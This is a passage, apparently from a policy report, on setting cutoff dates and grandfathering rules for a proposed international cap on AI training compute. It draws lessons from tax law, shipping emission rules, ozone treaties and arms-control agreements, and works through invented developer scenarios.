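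A date that old no longer separates speculators from other fishers. Someone who began fishing for ocean pout in 2001 and was still doing so in 2015 was plainly not a speculator, and a council would find it hard to exclude them for missing a 1996 date. If owners expect councils to give way in such cases, they will also take new dates less seriously. Because control dates don't expire, owners can't tell from the list which ones a council still intends to use.

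AI negotiators could copy one piece of advice from the notices. A notice on hake fishing in the Federal Register (2012), the US government's official journal, tells owners to "locate and preserve records" of their permits and catches. When a compute cap is announced, negotiators could ask developers to submit records of their finished models within a few weeks, while they are still easy to check.

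### An expiry date and a timetable

Governments could announce that the cutoff lapses unless they adopt the treaty's text by a certain day. A developer deciding whether to hold back would then know the longest it might have to wait for a text. A developer that waited a year would lose a year of sales, but if training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, it could then train an equally good model with a third of the computation.

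The time limit has to allow for the length of the negotiations. In the invented calendar, governments publish the draft in March of year 2 and adopt the text in October. The Australian rule would be satisfied on the first day, because it requires only a draft. A six-month limit on adoption would expire in September, a month before the text is adopted. If the cutoff then moved to the day of adoption, model B, which its developer finished in July, would become exempt. A twelve-month limit would avoid this.

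A second time limit should cover ratification. Four years from signature would be enough for the example, which needs 25 months, and would just have been enough for START I. The test ban treaty has never taken effect. If it had come with a cutoff on the same terms, the cutoff would have lapsed in September 2000, and nobody would still be holding back for the treaty.

However, an expiry date gives opponents of the cutoff a reason to stall. A government whose developers have trained new models during the talks could escape the cutoff by delaying the talks past the limit. Suppose developers think the announced date has a 90 percent chance of surviving if governments adopt the text on time and no chance if they are late. If the risk of lateness is 30 percent, the chance of survival (q in the earlier calculations) is 63 percent, slightly below the two thirds needed to deter developers from hurrying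 in the main example. If a longer limit cuts that risk to 10 percent, q rises to 81 percent. Negotiators should therefore choose a limit that they are nearly certain to meet, even if developers have to wait longer.

Governments could also remove the reward for delay by releasing developers only from the expiry date onwards. Suppose the twelve months run out in March of year 3 with no text, and governments later agree on a new cutoff. A model finished while the first cutoff was in force would stay outside the exemption, while one trained after March of year 3 and before the new cutoff could qualify. This would produce some odd results, since a newer, stronger model might be exempt when an older one wasn't. But nobody would gain by training early in the hope that the talks ran late, and a developer who had waited wouldn't be worse off than one who hadn't. The Australian rule and the Canadian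 postponement instead moved the date for everyone, including people who had ignored the announcement.

A published timetable with dates for releasing a revised draft, settling the threshold and adopting the text makes the expiry date more believable. Developers could see a missed date at once and judge the treaty's chances, whereas Canadians had to guess from months of silence whether their tax increase would go ahead. The threshold should come early in the timetable because developers can't plan without it. Under MIRI's draft, emergency changes to the threshold after the treaty is in force similarly expire after thirty days unless they are approved.

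### If the final cap differs from the announced one

The announcement should include the later cutoff that the previous section suggested for models that fall between the announced cap and a lower final one. Suppose the draft in March of year 2 has a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and governments then adopt one of 10²⁴. A rule adapted from the Australian protection might exempt a model between the two figures if its developer started training before governments published the lower figure and finished within six months of that day. The six-month limit would stop a developer from getting an exemption for a run it started in name only and completed years later. Models above 10²⁵ FLOP would still have to meet the original cutoff in March.

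The table applies this rule to the four models from the invented calendar, using made-up sizes and assuming that governments first publish the new figure when they adopt the text. The last column covers a cap that rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | If the cap falls to 10²⁴ | If the cap rises to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | April–August, year 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt |
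| B | February–July, year 2 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Exempt under the special rule | Below the cap |
| C | July–December, year 3 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Not exempt | Below the cap |
| D | November, year 4–March, year 5 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Not exempt | Not exempt |

Only Model B needs the special rule. If its developer had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule wouldn't have helped, because the model would have exceeded even the announced cap and missed the March cutoff.

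The rule does give developers a new reason to rush. If news leaks in August that the cap will probably fall, they will start training models just under 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the final limit. Training one takes about three days on 100,000 H100 chips. Governments could reduce this rush by publishing a lower figure as soon as they seriously consider it, without waiting for the whole text, but each delegation would have a reason to keep quiet until its own developers were ready.

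Announcing the lowest likely figure, as the previous section recommended, avoids this rush and, in the example, sets developers back only slightly. A developer who wanted to train a model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March would have to wait seven months, until governments adopted the higher cap in October, but would then need only about half the computation for the same result. If governments instead start with too high a figure, the exempt models above the final cap will remain permanently. The special rule is still useful in case even the lowest likely figure turns out to be too high.

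## Rules that protect contracts signed before the cutoff

Lawmakers often pair an early cutoff with an exemption for contracts signed before the announcement. Germany let owners keep the tax relief on ships they had already ordered, and Finland spared directors whose companies had already agreed to an early sale. Someone who signed before the announcement usually wasn't reacting to it, so exempting the contract does little or nothing to reward rushing. It also protects people who can no longer change their plans without a heavy loss.

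The exemption for signed contracts can reduce pressure to move the cutoff date later. In the invented calendar, a strict cutoff in March of year 2 would deprive model B's developer of a model it had already paid to train. That developer would then lobby for a later date, which would also exempt companies with a much weaker case.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a commitment, because anyone who benefits from having made one before the cutoff will look for the cheapest one that qualifies.

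### Written binding contracts in American tax law

American tax law has one of the most detailed definitions. A company that buys a machine normally deducts the price from its taxable income over several years. To encourage investment, Congress has sometimes let companies deduct much of the price in the first year. The 2017 tax law let them deduct the whole price at once for equipment acquired after 27 September 2017. The share they could deduct in the first year shrank from 2023 onwards, reaching 40 percent for most equipment put into use in 2025. A law of 4 July 2025 then restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025.

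Under both laws, equipment counts as acquired no later than the day the company entered into a written binding contract for it (IRS, 2026). A company that ordered a $10 million machine on 15 January 2025 and received it that autumn could therefore deduct only $4 million under this provision. If it had ordered the machine on 21 January, it could have deducted all $10 million. An earlier deduction likewise excluded equipment under contracts in effect before 11 September 2001, according to IRS advice on that law.

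These cutoffs grant a benefit, so they are meant to discourage delay. If the full deduction had started only when Congress passed the law, companies that heard about the bill would have postponed their orders for months. The earlier date removed that reason to wait, and the contract rule denied the deduction to buyers who had already committed to a purchase without it. Buyers of machinery therefore often want to prove that they had no binding contract before the cutoff, but a compute cap would give developers the opposite incentive.

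To count as binding, a contract must be enforceable under state law against the buyer or a company whose obligations the buyer took over. If it limits the damages for breaking it to a set amount, that amount must be at least 5 percent of the total price, or $500,000 on a $10 million machine. An option to buy doesn't count, since its holder may decide not to buy. Neither does a letter of intent, or a supply agreement that leaves the quantity and design open. If the buyer has a period in which to cancel, the contract sets the acquisition date only once that period ends. This matters because, as a comment letter in Tax Notes explains, a buyer who can still cancel may decide whether to go ahead in light of the new deduction.

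NBAA (2018), an association for American business aviation, asked the IRS to apply the 5 percent floor only to the buyer's damages. Otherwise a contract could fail the test because of a low limit on what the seller would owe, even though only the buyer was claiming the deduction. NBAA also pointed out that the yearly reductions in the deduction started a year later for anyone who already had a binding contract, so a buyer who hoped in 2017 that a contract would fail the test might have hoped in 2022 that one would pass. The two sides can often decide whether a contract passes by limiting damages to 4 or 5 percent in a clause that neither expects to use.

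A rule on executive pay also covers what happens to a protected contract afterwards. Section 162(m) of the tax code stops public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year in pay for each of their top executives. Until 2017 the limit didn't cover performance bonuses. Congress removed that exception for later tax years but exempted pay under a written binding contract in effect on 2 November 2017. The change was proposed that day, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2018).

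The IRS's *Exec Comp Guidance Addresses Covered Employees, Grandfather Rule* (2018) exempts only what the company legally owed on the cutoff date. In one example, a plan offers an executive $1.5 million for meeting a target but lets the company reduce the bonus to $400,000. The company pays $500,000, and only $400,000 of it is exempt. If the company can cancel a contract without the executive's consent, the exemption ends on the day such a cancellation could have taken effect. A large pay rise also ends the exemption. In another example, a company raises an exempt salary from $1.8 million to $2.4 million in 2020, and the whole salary loses its exemption from then on, including the original $1.8 million.

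Negotiators could adapt both rules for a compute cap. A developer with an exempt contract for 10,000 chips would lose the exemption if it later enlarged the order to 50,000. If the original contract let the developer buy up to 50,000 chips but required it to pay for only 10,000, the exemption would cover 10,000.

### Money spent and work begun

Because contracts are quick to sign, other laws require evidence that a project has physically started or has cost its owner money. American tax credits for wind and solar power have used both tests.

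The July 2025 law ends these credits for wind and solar farms that enter service after 2027, but exempts any whose construction begins by 4 July 2026. Under the older guidance, a developer could show that construction had begun either by starting significant physical work or by spending at least 5 percent of the project's total cost, according to Mondaq. For a $200 million solar farm, a developer could meet the spending test by buying $10 million of transformers and storing them in a warehouse, without doing any work on the site.

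Three days after the law passed, President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent the "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". The Treasury responded with the IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements* (2025), or Notice 2025-42, which withdrew the spending test for everything except small solar projects of up to 1.5 megawatts. According to Husch Blackwell's *Treasury Guidance Tightens "Beginning of Construction" Standards for Clean Energy Tax Credits*, the notice came out on 15 August and did not affect projects begun under the old guidance before 2 September. Although the notice was meant to prevent a rush, developers still had about two and a half weeks to start projects under the old guidance.

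The remaining physical-work test depends on the kind of work, not the amount. Digging a wind turbine's foundation or mounting racks for solar panels counts, but planning, raising money, getting permits and clearing the site don't. Work in a factory can count if the developer has a binding contract for it, unless the manufacturer normally keeps the part in stock. Without that exclusion, a developer could claim to have started construction by ordering a standard part.

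The IRS set no minimum amount of work, although one stated aim was to have a "substantial portion" of each exempt project built by the deadline. A single day's digging could qualify. But the developer must also keep building. The IRS assumes it has done so if the project enters service within four calendar years after the year in which work began, so a project begun in June 2026 has until the end of 2030. After that, the developer has to show that it kept working or had a good excuse, such as bad weather or a late permit. The requirement to keep building is probably a better filter than the test for starting, because it makes a token start expensive to maintain.

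The Clean Air Act, America's main air pollution law, applies stricter standards to new plants, and its cutoff comes before the final rule. Under Section 111, a factory or power station counts as new if construction begins after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes the standard, or after it publishes the standard if there was no earlier proposal. Owners who start building between proposal and publication have to guess what the final standard will require. The agency's general rules treat construction as begun once an owner has "entered into a contractual obligation" to carry out a continuous building programme within a reasonable time. Under a related permit programme, such a contract counts only if the owner has the necessary permits and couldn't cancel without "substantial loss". The "substantial loss" test is vaguer than the 5 percent test, but harder to meet with a contract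 clause written just to qualify.

In April 2012 the EPA proposed limits on carbon dioxide from new power stations, but it later withdrew them and published a different proposal on 8 January 2014. The final standard of October 2015 applied to stations whose construction began after the January 2014 date, so it did not cover those started in 2013. Negotiators who replace their first draft of a compute cap with a very different one could likewise move the cutoff to the date of the new draft. But developers that had ignored the first draft would be the most eager for this change.

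### Unfinished factories and early keels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based each country's production limit on its 1986 production. This was hard on countries with half-built plants, so Article 2(6) let them add those plants' output to their 1986 figures.

A plant qualified only if it was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day the Montreal Protocol opened for signature. The country's legislation had to provide for the plant before 1 January 1987, and the country had to complete it by 31 December 1990. The extra output couldn't raise national consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year. Negotiators wrote the clause for the Soviet Union, which had plants in its five-year plan.

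The condition about legislation is the most useful for AI, because a ministry can easily backdate a contract with a factory its own government owns but would find it much harder to backdate a law that other people have already read. The last two conditions limited how long the exemption could stay open and how much it could add.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote a rule without a completion deadline, which led to a rush to qualify before the cutoff. In 2008 it adopted strict limits on nitrogen oxides from ships' engines. In the waters off North America, the limits apply to ships whose keels were laid on or after 1 January 2016. The keel is the spine along the bottom of the hull. Navigator Magazine explains that shipyards used to build upwards from the keel and deliver the ship within about 18 months, so laying it was a fair sign that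 work had begun. Yards now build large sections of hull in workshops and lower them into the dock, so they can lay a keel long before they intend to build the rest.

The United States' *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023) examined 9,518 ships that called at American ports in 2021. Of these, 2,150 had keels laid in 2015 and eight had keels laid in 2016. The table shows the time between keel laying and completion.

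| Year completed | Ships | Keel from that year or the year before | Keel at least two years older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 621 | 80% | 20% |
| 2016 | 585 | 85% | 15% |
| 2017 | 532 | 1% | 99% |
| 2018 | 366 | 8% | 92% |
| 2019 | 490 | 27% | 73% |
| 2020 | 410 | 36% | 64% |
| 2021 | 271 | 55% | 45% |

Only one of the 585 ships in the 2016 figures had a keel laid that year. The figures look normal only because of keels laid in 2015.

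A slump in shipbuilding could also have left American ports with few ships under the new rule. To check this, the United States compared the ships that called in 2021 with those that called in 2015. Their ages were similar when counted from completion but very different when counted from the laying of the keel, so owners were still buying new ships and yards were building them on old keels. The American figures may overstate the worldwide effect, since owners could send ships with old keels to America and use the others elsewhere. In *Perceived shortcomings of regulation 13 of MARPOL Annex VI* (2024), the United States and seven other countries report that owners did less of this than expected. They also found yards using 2015 keels in new ships as late as 2022. The Baltic and North Seas had a later cutoff, 1 January 2021, and yards similarly rushed to lay keels in 2020. Of the larger ships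 completed in 2021 and 2022, only 21 percent had a keel laid after the cutoff and an engine certified to the new standard.

According to TradeWinds, shipbuilders in China and Japan placed up to 200 orders at their own yards before the end of 2015 without having buyers, intending to sell the orders later. Someone who wanted a ship in 2018 could then buy one of these orders and be covered by the old rule, even if they had planned nothing in 2015.

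The IMO used a different test for the Norwegian Sea. Under the amendment, which it adopted in October 2024 and reprints in IMO (2026), a ship is new if any of the following is true:

- its building contract dates from 1 March 2026 or later
- it has no building contract, and the yard laid its keel on or after 1 September 2026
- the yard delivers it on or after 1 March 2030

An owner who signed in February 2026 can use the older kind of engine if the ship is delivered in 2029, but not if it is delivered in April 2030. *New ECAS for the Canadian Arctic, Norwegian Sea and North-East Atlantic Ocean*, from the ship certifier DNV, concludes that owners can no longer escape the limits by laying keels early. They still had almost 17 months to escape them by signing contracts early. But signing a building contract commits an owner to much more than laying a keel does, and the delivery deadline stops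 yards from stockpiling building slots for a decade.

At the same meeting, the IMO set limits for the Canadian Arctic and kept the keel test. It brought the cutoff forward to 1 January 2025, according to Bureau Veritas, another certifier. Yards therefore had less than three months after adoption to lay extra keels. The Norwegian rule took effect only in March 2026, so it is too soon to compare the results.

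### A developer with three contracts and no training run

The simplest contract rule would exempt any model whose developer had signed the contract for its chips before the cutoff. If the cutoff were March of year 2, when the draft is published, the rule would exempt model B, because its developer signed in December of year 1. Models C and D would miss the cutoff by a year or more.

Now add a fifth developer, E. By March it has signed three contracts, but it hasn't begun a training run. The figures are invented.

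| E's commitment | Price | Other uses | Loss if E can't train above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100 chips | $1.6 billion | Running existing models, training below the cap, resale | $320 million |
| A cloud cluster for one year | $300 million | The same work, or subletting | $90 million |
| Power for ten years | $500 million | Supplying any data centre, or resale | $50 million |

All three contracts would pass the American contract test if E had to pay at least 5 percent of the price to cancel them. But the tax test works because the contract identifies the machine that qualifies for the deduction. E's contracts specify chips, hours and megawatts, while the exemption would go to a model that none of them describes. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, E's own chips could exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. In a year they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 600 times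 the cap. A rule that exempted whatever E trained on them would have almost no upper limit. It would also exempt nearly every large developer, since most of them have chips on order at any given time.

Hardly anything E has bought is useful only for a run above the cap. The chips are standard products, of the kind that the wind and solar rules exclude as inventory, and the training data can go into a smaller model. The high-speed network that joins thousands of chips into one machine is more specialised, because running finished models needs less of it. E may also have spent money on small trial runs to choose settings for the large one. A cap would therefore probably waste only a modest part of E's spending, unless many developers try to sell chips at once and the price collapses.

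A narrower rule might exempt a model above the cap only on these conditions:

- Before the announcement date, the developer had a binding contract with an unrelated company for a particular training run, and the contract stated its size in FLOP.
- Cancelling would have cost at least a quarter of the price. Options, letters of intent and rights to expand an order don't count.
- The developer gave its government a copy within 30 days of the announcement.
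- Training ends within twelve months of the announcement and stays within the stated size.
- The developer doesn't enlarge the contract or transfer the exemption to another company.

E fails the first condition. Most developers would too, because they generally buy computing capacity and decide later how to divide it among models. Model B might also fail, and would then need a separate exemption for runs already under way. That exemption is easier to defend because nobody can resell the computation in a half-trained model. The contract rule is therefore of little use, since a version loose enough to help E would exempt much of the industry, and one tied to a particular run would cover hardly anyone.

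The loose version would also make rumours more dangerous. In the earlier example, a developer who heard a rumour had to spend an extra $1 billion to finish a model before the announcement, and might not manage it. Under the loose version, it would only have to sign a contract, which it could do in an afternoon. The most it could lose is the cancellation fee, which is $80 million on a $1.6 billion order with the 5 percent floor. If an exempt model is still worth $10 billion, signing early pays when there is more than a 0.8 percent chance that governments announce the cap and it takes effect. Raising the floor doesn't solve this, because the fee would have to exceed $2 billion, more than the price of the chips, to deter a developer who puts that chance at 20 percent.

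### Contracts between affiliated companies

A contract between unrelated companies is fairly good evidence of its date. The supplier has its own copy, the buyer's bank has a record of the deposit, and both sides would take a risk by agreeing to lie. When one corporate group owns both the AI developer and the data centre, as Google does, it controls both copies. The shipbuilders who ordered from themselves did so before the deadline, so they didn't need to falsify anything. An AI group that had missed its deadline could sign such a contract afterwards and backdate it.

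In tax law, Notice 2025-42 lets a parent company sign one master contract for components and later assign some of them to an affiliate that owns a particular wind farm. This suits developers, who often set up a separate company for each project. The same rule for AI would let a group sign for a large block of computing power before the cutoff and decide years later which subsidiary's model to exempt.

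Negotiators could refuse to count contracts between companies in the same group, as the narrower rule does. But a developer that rents its chips could then qualify while one that owns them couldn't, even if both had made the same plans. The American depreciation rules address a similar difference with a separate test for things a company builds itself, based on when it began significant physical work or had spent more than 10 percent of the cost. The equivalent test for AI would be whether the training run had already begun.

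Governments could ask for evidence that dates from before the announcement and that the developer can't easily create later, such as a planning application or a deposit paid through an outside bank. A developer could also lodge a digital fingerprint of a contract with a public register, which proves that the contract existed on that day without revealing its contents. But a developer could lodge fingerprints of a hundred different contracts and later reveal only the most useful one, so the register would have to limit the number or require the full text.

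In a treaty, each government would also be judging its own companies. Suppose a Chinese developer has a contract with a state-owned cloud company dated February of year 2. American officials would have to accept the Chinese government's word for that date or ask to see confidential business records. Chinese officials would have the same problem with a contract between two parts of an American company. The Montreal Protocol avoided some of this by requiring earlier national legislation, but national laws rarely authorise a particular AI model.

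### Paying developers instead

If the aim is to spare E from loss, governments could compensate E and still forbid the model. By the table's figures, E would lose $460 million. An exemption would be worth $10 billion to E, over 20 times as much, and would leave another model above the cap in use. If chip prices fell by half, E's total loss would rise to $940 million, still less than a tenth of the exemption's value.

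Without compensation, E would probably have to bear the loss itself. Courts in many countries release people from contracts that have become illegal to perform, but E could still legally buy chips and electricity, even though it would have less use for them.

Voters may dislike compensating large technology companies for obeying a safety rule. A developer and a friendly supplier could also agree on an enormous cancellation fee when they first hear of the talks, then claim it from the government. Limiting payment to the buyer's actual loss after resale would prevent some of this, as would refusing claims on contracts between affiliated companies. Kaplow's objection also applies to full compensation, but paying only half the loss would leave developers some reason to consider a coming cap when they order chips.

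A government could instead take over E's chip order at the contract price. It could then use the hardware for its own work or rent it out for training below the cap, and inspectors would know where 50,000 chips are. This would cost $1.6 billion upfront, though the government would get much of that back if the chips kept their value.

Each country could pay its own developers by whatever method it chose. If the United States paid E too much, American taxpayers would bear the cost, and China would not need to examine E's contracts. But if the United States wrongly exempted a model, China would be affected too.

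## What states and firms did before earlier treaty cutoffs

Treaties on weapons, chemicals and wildlife have needed a date to separate what already existed from what came later. Some negotiators chose a day in the past, some a day close to signature, and some a period years ahead. Their choices allow a rough check of whether states and firms rush to act before a cutoff.

The check is rough because ordinary growth looks much like a rush to beat the cutoff. Governments tend to negotiate limits on things that are already growing in number, and a factory that raised its output by 10 percent in the year before a cutoff may have done the same every year for a decade. Only an increase beyond its usual growth counts as front-running. It also matters when people learned of the date and whether they still had time to act on it.

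### Dates that had already passed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them. The five are those that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1969). The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968). The cutoff was therefore 18 months before the first signatures and more than three years before the treaty took effect.

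The UN General Assembly called for a non-proliferation treaty in 1961, and the United States put forward a draft in August 1965, so a government that wanted the bomb had plenty of warning that a treaty might come. But it couldn't have known the cutoff date. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967, the cutoff of 1 January 1967 was already almost eight months in the past. No country tested its first nuclear device between China's test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974.

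The date deserves little credit for that, because hardly any country could have tested in time. India is the most likely exception. It had been separating plutonium since the mid-1960s, and a cutoff at entry into force would have given it until March 1970 to test a nuclear device, though we can only guess whether it would have tried.

An explosion was a good qualifying event because other countries can detect one from far away. Nobody has had to examine laboratory records to settle who qualified. Most outside experts think Israel had its first weapons by about 1967, but it has never openly tested one, so it would not have qualified even with a somewhat later cutoff.

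The date has lasted because any amendment needs the votes of all five countries it favours. But a country that the date excludes can stay out of the treaty. India, France, Brazil and Argentina were among 21 countries that abstained when the UN voted on the text, according to the bulletin of the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. Brazil and Argentina joined in the 1990s, but India never did, and it built its own arsenal. China could likewise stay out of a compute cap if the cutoff date left it with few exempt models, and the cap would be much less useful without China.

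The Montreal Protocol's baseline was each industrial country's production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, over a whole year, 1986, rather than on a single day. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Formal talks had opened only in December 1986, so a factory that began producing more then could have added at most a few weeks' extra output to the baseline.

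Producers had some earlier warning, because governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, but there is little sign that they inflated the 1986 figures. World output of the two most common CFCs rose again in 1987, when extra production could no longer earn most countries a larger allowance. Demand was growing, which probably explains the 1986 increase as well. Countries could get more than a 1986 allowance mainly through the clause for half-built plants, described in the previous section.

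### A battleship finished nineteen days before the talks

In the summer of 1921 the United States invited the other naval powers to Washington to discuss limiting their fleets. On 12 November the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap their unfinished battleships and many old ones. His list for Japan included its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which had entered service on 24 October.

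Japan's delegates replied that the *Mutsu* was complete and in commission. They kept it and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*, in exchange. But the *Mutsu* carried 16-inch guns, larger than those on nearly all existing battleships. Japan would have two such ships, while Hughes's plan left the United States with one and Britain with none. Article II of the treaty, which the powers signed on 6 February 1922, therefore let the United States finish two more and Britain build two new ones. In return, the Americans scrapped two older ships and the British four. The ceilings on total tonnage also rose by 5 percent, from the 500,000 tons that Hughes had proposed for the United States and Britain to 525,000, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan.

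The Japanese navy hurried at most the last few weeks of work on the *Mutsu*, since workers had laid its keel in June 1918, three years before the invitation to the Washington Conference. To settle the dispute over this one ship, the powers allowed five large battleships that Hughes's plan would have excluded. Part of the difficulty was that a navy decides for itself when to commission a ship, much as a developer decides when to call a model finished.

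If a Chinese developer finished a model three weeks before talks on a compute cap, and American negotiators refused to count it as an existing model, the Americans might eventually let China keep it and claim two more for themselves. To limit the damage, negotiators could follow the precedent of the older ships and let a developer keep a borderline model if it retired another one whose weights nobody had published.

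### Silos and submarines in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, from November 1969 until their leaders signed it on 26 May 1972. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build more silos for land-based missiles after 1 July, five weeks after signature. For submarines, the cutoff was the day of signature, and each side could keep the boats it then had in service or under construction.

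An agreed statement let both sides complete silos under active construction on 26 May, while the ban covered only those begun after 1 July. The ban therefore didn't cover a silo begun in June, but no text expressly allowed either side to finish it. The agreement entered into force on 3 October, but the delegates had agreed in May that, until then, neither side would do anything the agreement was going to forbid.

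The Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based missiles in the years before the freeze, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 1972 it had about 1,600 launchers in service or under construction, compared with 1,054 for the United States. But the Soviet build-up had begun in the mid-1960s, before the talks, and the United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967.

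American briefing notes from the month of signature, reproduced in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), acknowledge that the Soviets may not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway. They also put Soviet output at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, the exact day of the submarine cutoff mattered little, since moving it from 26 May to 1 July would have let in less than one extra boat.

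Counting boats under construction might still have tempted a yard to begin extra hulls and finish them later, as shipbuilders did with keels in 2015. To guard against this, the negotiators agreed to a protocol that capped the Soviet Union at 62 modern submarines and 950 launchers on them, and the United States at 44 and 710. Each new launcher above 740 for the Soviet Union or 656 for the United States had to replace an older one. Negotiators of a compute cap could similarly limit the number of exempt models, so that a mistake about the date would do less harm.

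The United States and the Soviet Union kept expanding their arsenals where the SALT I agreement set no limit. It didn't cover bombers or count warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out, so both countries could fit several warheads to each missile. The delegates also failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union didn't accept, and the Soviets later deployed a much larger successor to one of their light missiles. Under a cap on training alone, developers could likewise put more computation into running their models, and a loose definition of training would help them do so.

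### The last nuclear tests

The clearest example of a government rushing to act before a cutoff is France during the nuclear test-ban talks of 1994–96. France hadn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1991, but in June 1995 President Chirac announced a final series of up to eight tests, to end by the following May, and said that France would then sign the treaty. It carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996.

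One stated purpose of France's tests was to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing, so France was acting because a ban was coming. Motive is rarely so easy to establish, and China's is less clear. China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, then stopped. That was somewhat faster than its five tests in the four years before the talks, but China had never stopped testing before then and may have been completing an existing programme.

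Both countries gained test measurements that a later ban couldn't take away, much as the developer of model C could keep the training data its model had produced. The countries weren't racing to get devices grandfathered, because the treaty didn't exempt any.

### Allowances based on future output

Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs too. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in January 2019.

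The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol bases each country's later allowance of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) mainly on its average use over three years. For most industrial countries those years were 2011–13, which had already passed when governments agreed the amendment in 2016. Developing countries had barely begun to switch to HFCs, so the same years would have given them very small allowances. The negotiators therefore chose 2020–22 for China and most other developing countries, and 2024–26 for India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states. Producers in China had more than three years' notice before the country's baseline period began.

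The incentive was large. Suppose China makes and uses one extra tonne of an HFC in 2021 alone. Its three-year average rises by a third of a tonne. The limit stays at the baseline from 2024 to 2028, then falls to 90 percent of it from 2029, 70 percent from 2035 and 50 percent from 2040. By the end of 2044, the extra tonne has earned

⅓ × (5 × 1 + 6 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.5 tonnes

of allowance. An individual company gains this only if its government divides the national total according to past output, but companies had every reason to expect that.

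It is harder to tell whether Chinese producers acted on the incentive. Chinese emissions of three major HFCs rose from the equivalent of 7.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*. That is growth of about 22 percent a year, but most of those years came before the baseline period. Emissions are also a poor guide to a single year's production, because HFCs leak from air conditioners long after they are made and China exports much of what it makes.

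The size of the resulting allowance, which critics point to, isn't proof of a rush either. China had to cap its use at the baseline in 2024 and must cut it by 10 percent by 2029, but the cap leaves room for growth, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth of world's total*. *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*, an article from the Australasian trade body VASA, puts the possible increase at up to 15 percent. Some of this room would have existed even if nobody had inflated anything, because the formula adds 65 percent of each developing country's baseline for an older group of refrigerants, and that baseline rests on use in 2009 and 2010.

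Price data can't establish whether firms raised output to win larger quotas. CHEAA, the Chinese appliance industry's association, reports that HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025 and that the government raised the 2026 quota for HFC-32, a common refrigerant, to ease supply. A race for quota would produce that pattern, with a glut while output still counted toward quotas and a shortage afterwards, but so would any limit tight enough to restrict supply.

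The most informative year is probably 2023, when output no longer counted towards China's baseline and the freeze hadn't yet begun. If producers had been running their plants mainly to earn quota, they should have cut back sharply that year, although some customers may have stocked up before the freeze. No published study seems to make this comparison while allowing for both the growth trend and the pandemic. India's baseline period ends on 31 December 2026 and its freeze starts in 2028, so its 2027 figures will allow the same test.

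The Chinese government acted as though it expected too much expansion. China ratified the Kigali Amendment in June 2021, halfway through its baseline period, according to IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute. On 28 December 2021, three ministries froze production capacity for five of the most widely used HFCs, two years before the amendment required a freeze on output, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. The rule also stopped owners from adding capacity when they renovated or moved a plant. It exempted projects that already had an approved environmental assessment, according to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*. But two of the three baseline years were nearly over by then, and companies with idle plant could still increase output in 2022.

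The market in carbon credits gives better evidence that chemical producers respond to such incentives. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a much stronger greenhouse gas, and for some years they could earn carbon credits by destroying it. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes two plants that produced less HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant when they couldn't claim credits and more once they could again. A third stopped making HCFC-22 when it had used up its credits, and restarted when it became eligible for more. Ordinary growth is an unlikely explanation, because each plant changed its production when its eligibility for credits changed. However, credits paid the plants almost at once, while extra HFC output in 2021 earned quota that a company could use only from 2024.

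The Montreal Protocol set the CFC baseline for developing countries at their average use in 1995–97, which was still in the future, with a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. The ceiling limited how much a country could gain by raising its use during those years. The Kigali Amendment also used a future period for developing countries but has no such ceiling. If a compute treaty based each country's allowance on its use over the next three years, developers would have a reason to keep every chip running, even on work that wasn't worth doing.

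### Wildlife sold before a trade ban

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has banned trade in many species on much the same timetable, so researchers can compare dozens of cases. Members vote on proposals at a conference every two or three years, and traders can read the proposals months beforehand. A ban takes effect 90 days after the conference ends unless members agree to a delay, according to an American *Notice to the Wildlife Import/Export Community* (2007).

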